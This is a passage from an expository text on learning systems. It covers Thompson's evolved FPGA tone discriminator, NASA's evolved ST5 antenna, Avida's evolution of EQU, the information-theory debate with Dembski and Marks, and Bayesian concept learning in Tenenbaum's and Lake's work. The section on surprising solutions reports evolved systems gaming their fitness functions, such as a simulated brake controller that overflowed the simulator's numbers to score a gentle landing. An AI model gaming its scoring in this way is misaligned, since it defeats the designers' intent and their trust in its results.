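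Thompson had a program test which cells mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells turned out to be necessary. Some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when their outputs were held constant. For most of them the effect was small, such as stray pulses or a short delay in switching. For one, performance became much worse, even though the result that cell computed was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

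A circuit that depends on such effects might work only in the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson cooled the chip by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening and heated it with a 60-watt light bulb. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C, centred on 31.2°C, that the population had experienced. At 43.0°C its output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C its output for the 1 kHz tone showed the opposite error. Lehman and colleagues describe the result less precisely, writing that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

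Thompson also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about 5,000 tests, the population again contained a perfect circuit. The first time had taken some 200,000 tests, so much of what the population had acquired carried over.

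The circuit also responded consistently to tones it had never received. Its output was steadily high for all frequencies from about 4.5 kHz up and steadily low for all those from about 1.6 kHz down. The training tones alone did not determine how the circuit should respond to 5 kHz, and nobody had written a rule for it. The circuit's inductive bias came from the physics of the chip and from whichever circuits the search happened to reach.

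### What Thompson supplied

Thompson chose the corner of the chip, the places where the signal entered and left, the encoding, the breeding procedure, the two tones and the scoring. He took the mutation rate from a theory of such searches and adjusted it after a little experimentation. He considered the design of a good scoring method a non-trivial task in its own right, and the failed earlier experiments support him. (How much of the answer a scoring rule can give away comes up again with evolved computer programs.)

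Thompson gave the search no working circuit to imitate and nothing like Samuel's list of promising features. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, a number with 542 digits. The search found the wiring, the function of each cell and a way of measuring time that engineers could not fully explain even after taking the circuit apart. Thompson argued that nobody could practically design such a circuit on paper, because the designer would have to keep track of the electrical interactions among every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers keep their work manageable by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other. Thompson thought a human designer would need much more silicon for the same task, though he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong.

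Samuel held that the programmer had put in anything that followed from the programmer's rules. That view is harder to defend for this circuit, because its behaviour also depended on one chip's physical details, which nobody had measured or written down.

Such experiments became rare soon afterwards. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute this to Xilinx discontinuing the chip and to companies no longer publishing what each configuration bit did. Other researchers had pointed to slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. After hobbyists and researchers had worked out the configuration format of a modern chip, Whitley and colleagues evolved unclocked circuits on it, including an oscillator whose frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. They also loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model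 and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so a circuit that relies on exact delays may well fail on another chip of the same model. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a successful repeat of the tone experiment on modern hardware, which makes it less likely that Thompson's result was a fluke of his chip.

### An antenna that flew in space

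NASA needed antennas for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites about half a metre across that would measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the antennas in a computer simulation of radio waves and built only the best designs. Each candidate was a small program for bending wire, made of instructions such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle". The fitness function multiplied together penalties for poor performance, such as signal reflected back from the antenna and weak transmission at angles where the satellite needed it.

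The mission's managers had also hired a contractor, who designed an antenna by conventional methods. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team tested them in pairs on a model of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency, one of each kind reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The team estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. According to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews, the computer's part of the work on the first design took about 10 hours.

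While the first evolved antenna was undergoing tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to transmit straight up. The team changed the system and evolved a new design in less than a month. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) call the antenna that flew on 22 March 2006 the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The mission also carried a conventional antenna.

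The quick redesign depended on human understanding as well as on the search. The first design had four identical arms, and the engineers recognized that this symmetry would always leave a gap in the signal directly overhead, so they switched to a single arm. Turing had expected an experimenter to speed up the search in this way, by tracing a weakness to its cause. The engineers also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build accurately, and set new targets and weights for each angle. The search then determined how the wire should bend.

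### Surprising solutions

Evolved designs have often surprised the people who set up the search. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories, many of them about fitness functions that rewarded something their designers had not intended. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that reached high speeds by falling over, so he had to let each creature settle before scoring began. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier, and quickly got nearly perfect scores. The controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator and came out as zero, which the fitness function scored as a very gentle landing.

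Other solutions were legitimate. One team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait at each possible amount of foot contact, and assumed that no gait could work if the feet never touched the ground. The search found one in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. Another team evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients whose end they could not sense. One organism stopped exactly at the end by counting its steps. Lehman and colleagues call this elegant, though a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

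Lehman and colleagues collected these stories by asking for them on mailing lists, then chose the best of 90 submissions. They write that the collection highlights how common such surprises are, but stories gathered this way can't show that, because nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. Surprise is also weak evidence of originality, and Turing's reply to Lovelace has the same weakness. The elbow-walking robot is better evidence, because the team had considered that case and thought it impossible.

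### Toffoli's objection

Toffoli wrote in 2000 that genetic algorithms had played only a modest role in science and engineering, and he did not think faster computers would change that. He thought genetic algorithms were superb for open-ended exploration and useful for improving an existing design. He expected no special advantage from them in deliberate, long-range design, where engineers must deliver a particular complicated thing.

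He argued that biological evolution never had to produce anything in particular. Natural selection required only some advantage over rivals. For the cheetah that advantage was speed, which now looks like the goal, but it could have been stealth or a different metabolism. People who insist on speed rule out most of the ways evolution might have produced something impressive.

His example of a deliberate design is a camera. A fitness function that rewards only a working camera gives no guidance until the lens, shutter, film transport and light-tight case are all in place. To guide the search, it has to recognize half-finished cameras, reward the right steps in the right order, and reject objects that look like cameras but do not work. Writing such a function requires knowing a great deal about building cameras, but the method is worthwhile only if writing the function takes much less knowledge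 than designing the object.

Thompson's circuit and the ST5 antenna do not refute this argument, because each is a single component with one main job, and Toffoli accepted that a component such as a lens could evolve quickly from a simple description of its function. Lehman and colleagues describe a case somewhat closer to the camera. In the 1990s professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could never invent even a table. He evolved several workable tables by rewarding separate properties, including a flat top, stability under a load and low weight, without prescribing four legs. People used one of the tables for nearly two decades. But a table has far fewer parts that depend on one another than a camera does, and a table top without legs already earns some credit for being flat.

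Toffoli also thought that evolution runs fastest when the target rises at a pace the species can follow. If one tree grows taller and gets more light, its offspring make the whole forest taller, and the next tree must grow taller still. No one has to plan the steps. Samuel's program did this on a small scale when Beta lost to Alpha and took over its scoring. An engineer's specification, by contrast, usually stays fixed. Researchers can also change the source of new candidates, for instance by using a language model instead of random mutation, a method covered later with evolutionary search for algorithms.

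### Who did the learning?

Thompson's finished circuit did not learn. Its 1,800 bits stayed the same however many tones it received. Whitley and colleagues say that their own circuits also do not adapt to changes in their surroundings. A fixed circuit can still be the product of learning, because people can also stop training a spam filter and keep using its weights. By the definition used for the spam filter, the computer, chip and scoring rule together were the learning system, and the circuit was what that system had learned.

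Thompson's system learned very differently from a person. Someone practising a skill tries something, notices the error and does it differently the next time. Samuel's Alpha did something similar when it adjusted its scoring between moves. No circuit in Thompson's population changed in response to the tones it received. Each circuit got a score, perhaps left some altered copies, and was discarded. This process resembles the evolution of the ear more than it resembles a child learning to tell two notes apart.

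Researchers can combine the two processes. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved neural networks whose connections could change during each network's life. This allowed each network to learn from reward and punishment which objects were food and which were poison. The networks scored well while ignoring the objects, because the experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so the networks only had to reverse their last answer. This strategy stopped working once the experimenters randomized the order.

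Most people with normal hearing can tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz after hearing each tone once, while Thompson's search used about 2.5 million half-second bursts. But the search began with random wiring, while the person already had an evolved ear and years of listening experience. A person who has learned to tell the tones apart can also usually adjust to a noisier room within a few minutes. When Thompson's chip got too hot, the circuit would keep making the same error until the chip cooled or someone reran the genetic algorithm.

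## Evolving computer programs, and how much the scoring rule gives away

Thompson's first attempts at scoring failed because they gave no credit for small improvements, and Toffoli doubted that a search would find a camera unless its scoring rule gave credit for half-finished ones. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much this partial credit matters. They evolved computer programs to do one difficult task, and varied only whether simpler tasks also earned a reward. They used Avida, a platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

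### Programs that copy themselves

An Avida program is a self-copying loop of simple instructions from a set of 26. The team wrote the first one by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each population started as 3,600 identical copies of this program, which filled the grid, so every new program replaced an existing one. A copy of the first program had 0.225 mutations on average, each of which changed, inserted or deleted an instruction. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so selection happens without the step in which a genetic algorithm picks parents by their scores.

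Copying takes processor time, which every program received in proportion to its length. A program received more if it performed certain logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest was EQU (short for "equals"), which compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. A program earned the reward only if all 32 bits were right, and only once in its life.

The instruction set has just one logic operation, nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A program has to build every other function out of nands. EQU takes at least five, more than any other function of one or two inputs. This is one way to do it, for inputs A and B:

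| Step | Operation | A=0, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=1, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program also has to read the strings, hold the intermediate results and give each nand the right pair. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

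Steps 1 and 4 compute two simpler functions, NAND and XOR, which the team also rewarded. The team rewarded nine functions in all, covering every function of one or two inputs except the one that repeats its input. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands the function needs, so NAND doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The multipliers combined, so a program that performed all nine functions got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none.

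### With and without partial credit

| Functions the team rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they went through more programs than those also rewarded for simpler functions, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without the other rewards nothing preserved the simpler functions that EQU could build on.

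No single simpler function was essential. The team tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved in at least one population in every case. Lenski and colleagues call the overall success rate of 34 per cent only slightly lower than the 46 per cent with all eight rewards in place. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it could also be a real effect that 50 populations were too few to confirm.

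The size of the rewards matters too. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5 per cent or less. The smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled a program's processor time, so the result of 23 out of 50 depends on large rewards as well as on having enough of them.

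### One line of descent

Avida can record every birth, so the team could trace a successful program back to its ancestor without gaps. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five of those steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half. One of these was step 110, which destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. The next mutation produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the team reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer perform it. In five of the 23 successful populations, a harmful mutation came just before the one that produced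 EQU, and in three of those five EQU depended on it.

The first program with EQU in this lineage had 60 instructions. When the team replaced them one at a time with an instruction that did nothing, they found that EQU needed 35 of them, and that 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. So although a single mutation completed EQU, most of the instructions it needed were already in use for other functions. That mutation also broke the function AND, but the reward for EQU more than made up for the loss. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

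### How much a reward can tell

Removing the simpler rewards cut the successes from 23 to none, so those rewards evidently supplied some information. Turing wrote in 1950 that if rewards and punishments are a teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of signals. His example was a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca". If the child could discover the text only by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", he would feel very sore by the end.

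Turing's limit follows from how information theory measures information. A yes-or-no signal conveys at most one *bit*, and picking out one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits. For a search that tests 50 candidates at a time, as Thompson's did, the most that a generation's scores can convey depends on how much of the result the search uses:

| What the search learns about 50 candidates | Possible results | Maximum information |
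|---|---|---|
| Which one is best | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| Which 25 are better than the other 25 | about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8 bits |
| The order of all 50 | 50 × 49 × … × 1 | 214 bits |

If each generation of Thompson's search had revealed only which of its 50 circuits was best, the search would have needed at least 319 generations to determine all 1,800 bits of a circuit. It ranked all 50 and still took about 4,100 generations, so it gained far less information than the scores could have provided. This is normal, because the limits assume that every result is equally likely beforehand. In a real search, many candidates are near-copies with almost the same score, and most of the rest are predictably worse.

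### MacKay's calculation and Worden's speed limit

Biologists have asked the same question about natural selection. In 1961 Motoo Kimura argued that a species could gain at most about one bit per generation. Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995, for both sexual and asexual species. If each pair has N offspring on average, his limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for a pair with four offspring. He counted only information expressed in the organisms' traits. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit.

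The British physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model a genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of ones, as in the example of breeding strings above. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which offspring mix the genomes of two parents, the gain per generation is proportional to √G.

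The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. Suppose G is 10,000. Random genomes have 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 ones. Selection also narrows the spread, but recombination restores much of it by combining the parents' ones in new ways, so the next generation can make another large gain. Mutation alone does this poorly, because most random changes to a fairly good genome make it worse.

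Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replied that MacKay's result does not apply to real organisms, because fitness does not add up one bit at a time. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so its usefulness is more like a product than a sum, and one missing enzyme reduces it to zero. He also objected that only an observer who already knew which bits were good could count them. EQU fits Worden's description better than MacKay's, because losing any of 35 instructions destroyed it. But with all nine rewards, the path to EQU had many separately rewarded stages.

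Worden's own limit does not hold in general either. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information as how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from what would happen without it. They proved that a population can gain at most

k × N × C

bits per generation. Here N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how unequal the candidates' chances of reproducing are. If the better half reproduces equally and the other half not at all, C is 1, so the limit is N bits without sex and 2N with it. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because they left chance out of their models. The most efficient selection is weak and acts on many parts of the genome at once, in a population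 where chance would otherwise decide the outcome.

Under this bound, as under Turing's, the information available grows with the number of candidates tested. Hledík and colleagues note that this also applies to genetic algorithms. A large population can gain much more than one bit per generation because each generation contains many separate tests.

### The objection that the programmer supplied the answer

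William Dembski and Robert Marks use information theory to argue that searches like these succeed only because of what people put into them. Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, which holds that an intelligent cause explains living things better than natural selection does. Marks is a professor of engineering at Baylor University. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) starts from searches for a small target among a vast number of candidates, where blind guessing is hopeless. They argue that no search method does better than blind guessing on average, so a successful search must have had help.

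They measure the help in bits. Let p be the probability that a blind search finds the target and q the probability that the actual search does. Then

active information = log₂(q/p)

If a blind search has one chance in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) of succeeding and the actual search succeeds half the time, the active information is 19 bits. The same measure applies to the rewards in Avida. Without the simpler rewards, a success rate above about 6 per cent would rarely produce 50 failures in a row, so those rewards probably raised the chance of evolving EQU from 6 per cent or less to about 46 per cent. That is at least 3 bits of active information, and perhaps many more.

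The claim about averages comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Averaged over every possible scoring rule, all search methods do equally well, as long as they never test the same candidate twice. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each can score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible scoring rules. If a search tries A and gets a 1, four rules remain. B and C each score 1 under two of those four, so neither is a better choice to try next. The same counting shows why the spam filter could not judge new messages without an inductive bias.

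The theorems are correct, but they average over every scoring rule, and under almost all of these the scores follow no pattern. How well a particular search works depends on the shape of its fitness surface, which *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) describes as the scores of all the candidates, arranged so that similar candidates are neighbours. If neighbours tend to have similar scores, a search that keeps good candidates and alters them slightly will beat blind guessing, even if nobody knows where the best candidates are. In Thompson's experiment, the similarity came largely from the physics of the chip. In Avida, it came from the instruction set and the rewards, both of which people designed, so the objection is stronger there.

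The definition of active information also takes for granted a set of candidates and a fixed target within it, as Erik (2007) describes in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*. EQU fits that description, but biological evolution, as Toffoli observed, did not have to produce anything in particular. A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the two probabilities. A search gets the same number of bits whether its programmer hid the answer in the scoring rule, wrote a good test, or benefited from a regularity in the world that nobody had noticed. So a high figure cannot show that the programmer supplied the solution. A person who learns faster than by blind guessing would also have active information.

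The dispute has continued for years, mostly over evolution in nature. Winston Ewert, a former student of Marks, criticized five evolutionary programs in 2014, including Avida and Thompson's chip. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) replies to his criticism of Avida. Devine, in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, disputes the "law of conservation of information", which Dembski uses to argue that natural processes cannot increase information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues that even the simplest organisms contain more information than chance can plausibly explain, and that natural selection created it. Part of its argument is that no other known natural process could have done so, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a designer did.

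Marks has also made the argument without mathematics. In his own simulation, predators called Bullies hunted a swarm of prey called Dweebs, and an evolutionary search looked for behaviour that would make the swarm last as long as possible. In the strategy it found, the Bullies chased a single Dweeb in circles while the other Dweebs huddled in a corner. When that Dweeb died, another took its place, until the swarm was destroyed. In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, which rejects the claim in its title, Marks grants that this was surprising but calls it "one of the possible solutions we had programmed". He applies the same reasoning to the robot that walked on its elbows.

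The program did allow that solution, but it also allowed every other solution. If allowing a solution counted as programming it in, Avida's designers would have programmed in all 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of 50 instructions, and inventing an alphabet would count as writing every book that uses it. Marks would accept a simulated robot as creative if it learned to jump a chasm "without any programming whatever". No person could pass a comparable test, because every learner starts with some way of generalizing.

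### Supplying a test and supplying a solution

Some scoring rules contain the answer. If fitness is the number of ones in a string of eight bits, whoever wrote the rule already knew that the best string was 11111111, and the search only reproduces it slowly. Turing's number puzzle, by contrast, provides a complete test for the answer, but most people who understand it still have to search before they find 81.

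EQU is closer to Turing's puzzle. Four yes-or-no answers, given in the last row of the table of nands, define EQU completely, so specifying it takes four bits. Writing out a particular 19-instruction program takes 19 × log₂ 26, or about 89 bits. Many programs perform EQU, so a search does not have to find all 89 bits, but the definition alone does not show how to write even one of those programs.

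The rewards for simpler functions revealed more about the solution than a test for EQU alone would have. To set the size of each reward, the team worked out how many nands the function needs, and doing that for EQU goes a long way towards finding the five-step method. But they rewarded every function of one or two inputs except the trivial one, not just those that lead to EQU, and no particular simpler function turned out to be necessary. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer for biology, but on the question of where the skill came from, it means that people supplied the stages and the search found programs that reached them.

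The programs are the best evidence for this division. All 23 successful populations had the same ancestor and the same rewards, and differed only in their random mutations. They took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, and their programs used between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it, though the count sometimes missed redundant instructions. If the reward table had contained the solution, these programs should have been much more alike.

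This was an extremely inefficient way to learn EQU. A student of logic who knows what "equals" means can work out the five nands on paper, and the team wrote their own version by hand. An Avida program could not use the definition, because the only effect of a correct output was more processor time. Over half of the populations went through millions of programs without finding EQU.

People do not have to fix every stage in advance. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a later Avida experiment with parasites, which took processor time from a host by performing the same logic function that the host used to collect resources. A function that had helped a host could become a weakness once parasites could perform it too. The experimenters still chose the nine functions, but each one's value to a host now depended partly on which parasites had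 evolved. This is close to Toffoli's example of the growing forest.

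## Bayesian inference learns a concept from one or a few examples

The searches in Avida took millions of programs, but people can often learn a new concept from a few examples. A child who has seen one giraffe will usually recognize the next one. *Bayesian inference* is one account of how a learner can generalize from so few examples. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, then revises each probability according to how well that hypothesis predicted the data.

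The method takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. For a hypothesis h and data X, Bayes's rule is

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / P(X)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees the data. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting those data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | X) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. To get P(X), the learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every hypothesis and adds up the results. P(X) is the same for all hypotheses, so it cancels out in a comparison of two:

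posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a game to study how people generalize. A short computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers picked at random from those the program accepts and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. People overwhelmingly conclude that the program accepts powers of two, although the even numbers and the numbers under 80 also fit. Bayes's rule can explain the preference. Each accepted number has a 1 in 6 chance of coming up as an example if the program accepts the powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), but only a 1 in 50 chance if it accepts the 50 even numbers. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about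 8.3. An example favours the smaller of two sets that both contain it, which Tenenbaum calls the *size principle*.

The prior can pull the other way. Suppose the player begins by thinking even numbers ten times as likely as powers of two, perhaps because they are more familiar:

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for powers of two | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 to 1 for even numbers |
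| 16 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 7 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 58 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | about 480 to 1 for powers of two |

To judge a new number, a Bayesian learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it, so the player does not have to settle on one. This calculation gives a cautious answer at first and becomes nearly all-or-none with more examples. If these two were the only hypotheses, the number 10 would have a 55 per cent chance of belonging after the first example and about 0.2 per cent after the fourth.

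The size principle would mislead a learner that had no prior. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 has four members and the full set of powers of two has six, so the four examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under the smaller set. A learner that went by likelihood alone would always choose the set of examples it had already seen and never generalize. The prior, which expresses the learner's inductive bias as probabilities, prevents this by giving "powers of two except 4 and 32" a very low probability, or none.

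The size principle also assumes that somebody drew the examples at random from the concept. If a player instead picks numbers without knowing the concept and asks about each one, a "yes" for 16 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it does not favour the smaller one.

### What people do with the examples

Eight people played Tenenbaum's game and rated 30 test numbers after each set of examples. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if not. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they accepted numbers in that range and became doubtful two or three numbers past either end.

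Tenenbaum's Bayesian model reproduced all three patterns. Its 5,083 hypotheses were all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties such as "odd", "prime" and "multiple of ten". He divided the prior equally between the two groups and gave every mathematical property the same share, so his model did not start with the 10 to 1 preference for even numbers used above. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings (R² = 0.91). Without the size principle, the figure fell to 74 per cent. A version that always chose the smallest fitting set instead of averaging over hypotheses accounted for 47 per cent.

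He found a similar pattern when people learned invented words from photographs. Someone who saw one Dalmatian with the label "blicket" was unsure how broadly the word applied. After three Dalmatians, people mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. If "blicket" meant any dog, three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

These results concern how people weigh hypotheses and give much less evidence about where the hypotheses come from. Tenenbaum based his two groups on earlier studies of which numbers people consider similar, so the model started with some human knowledge of numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt how much the size principle matters. They used a larger collection of human judgements, covering 255 sets of one to four examples, and measured the gap between people and several versions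 of the model on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The gap for the best-fitting version was 0.30. Removing the size principle raised it only to 0.33, but replacing the average with a single best hypothesis raised it to 0.60.

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same game to o1-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. After one example, it mostly accepted only that number, whereas people generalized to others. After four examples, it came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did. Language models have improved greatly since then, and Bazigaran and Sohn wanted newer ones tested.

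### Handwritten characters as small programs

People can do more with most concepts than decide what belongs to them. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter can recognize it in another person's handwriting, copy it, guess the order of the pen strokes and invent a similar letter. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built a model to do all of these from a single image, using a method they called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL).

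They also built Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Greek, Korean and an invented script from the cartoon *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character online, and the website recorded their pen movements and the finished images. Lake and colleagues trained BPL on 964 characters from 30 of the alphabets, known as the background set, and tested it on characters from the other 20, for which it received only images.

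In BPL, each character is a small program for drawing. To make up a new character, the model does the following:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many simple movements, separated by brief pauses, make up each stroke.
2. It chooses each movement from a library of 1,250 typical ones. The choice depends on the movement before, and the model then varies the shape and size.
3. It decides where each stroke begins: in a position of its own, or at the start, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke.

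A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that begins partway along it. Running the program produces a particular drawing of the T. Each run varies the strokes slightly, as a person's hand does, and then puts ink on the page. The probability of the whole result has three factors:

P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

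The first factor is the prior over characters, which is higher for characters whose strokes are common in the background alphabets. The second models how much one person's T may differ from another's, and the third models ink and blurred or stray pixels.

### Finding the program behind an image

Recognizing a character means working backwards from the image to a program that could have produced it. There are too many possible programs to test them all. BPL first thins the lines of the image to a width of one pixel. An imaginary pen then traces them many times along partly random routes. The pen tends to go straight on at a junction, and lifting it counts as much against a route as a turn of 45 degrees. The model stops after 150 tracings, or sooner if it has found 100 different strokes. It splits the strokes into movements, scores the resulting programs and adjusts the best ones until they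 match the image closely.

For a recognition test, BPL keeps the five best programs for each character and fits them to the new image, allowing for the usual variation in handwriting. The fit is scored as the logarithm of a probability, so less negative is better. In one example, the matching image scored −646, while images of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. BPL also fits programs for the new image to the original one, because this improved its accuracy in early trials.

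This search approximates Bayes's rule, and people designed it specifically for line drawings. The rule specifies how to compare programs but gives no practical way to find good ones.

### Recognizing a character after one example

In the main test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to pick the same character from 20 in the same alphabet, drawn by somebody else. Guessing would give 95 per cent errors. Lake and colleagues compared BPL with several neural networks, learning systems with layers of adjustable weights. They also retrained some of the models on only five background alphabets, because few people know 30:

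| | Errors, 30 background alphabets | Errors, two sets of 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Network trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% | – |
| Network trained to name the background characters | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical network for learning from few examples | 34.8% | – |
| Direct comparison of the two images | 38.8% | – |

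People brought their own experience with writing, so the background sets do not apply to them. The difference between people and BPL is too small to show that BPL was better. Forty people did 10 trials each and made 18 errors in total (4.5 per cent), and BPL made about 13 in the same number of trials. In a later review, Lake and colleagues treated 4.5 per cent as an upper limit on human error because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

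Lake and colleagues then changed parts of BPL to see which ones it needed. When they made it treat each character as a single long stroke, errors rose to 14.0 per cent. Errors rose to 11.0 per cent when they tripled the model's learned estimate of how much drawings vary. The second result shows that this estimate has to be about right, but not that the model had to learn it, since a person might have set a good value by hand.

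Lake and colleagues also removed the preferences BPL had learned for particular movements, starting positions and connections between strokes, and its error rate rose only from 3.3 to 3.5 per cent. BPL could therefore recognize characters without most of what it had learned about how they usually look. The division into strokes, which people supplied, mattered much more.

### Could judges pick out the machine?

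For the other tasks, judges saw drawings by people and by BPL side by side and tried to identify the machine's. A score of 50 per cent means that they could not tell:

| What the judges compared | Correct for BPL | Correct for altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of a given character | 52% | 80% with too much variation; 65% with single-stroke characters |
| Films of the same character being drawn | 59% | 71% with random stroke order and direction |
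| New characters for a given alphabet | 49% | 69% without the learned preferences |
| New characters with no alphabet given | 51% | 68% with single-stroke characters; 64% without the learned preferences |

The learned preferences mattered, at least for inventing characters. A model can recognize a shape without knowing which shapes are typical, but it needs that knowledge to invent plausible ones.

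The conditions made it somewhat easier for BPL to pass. People had only three seconds to draw each character they invented, because complex characters would have revealed that a person drew them. They also drew with a computer mouse or trackpad, which limited how much skill they could show.

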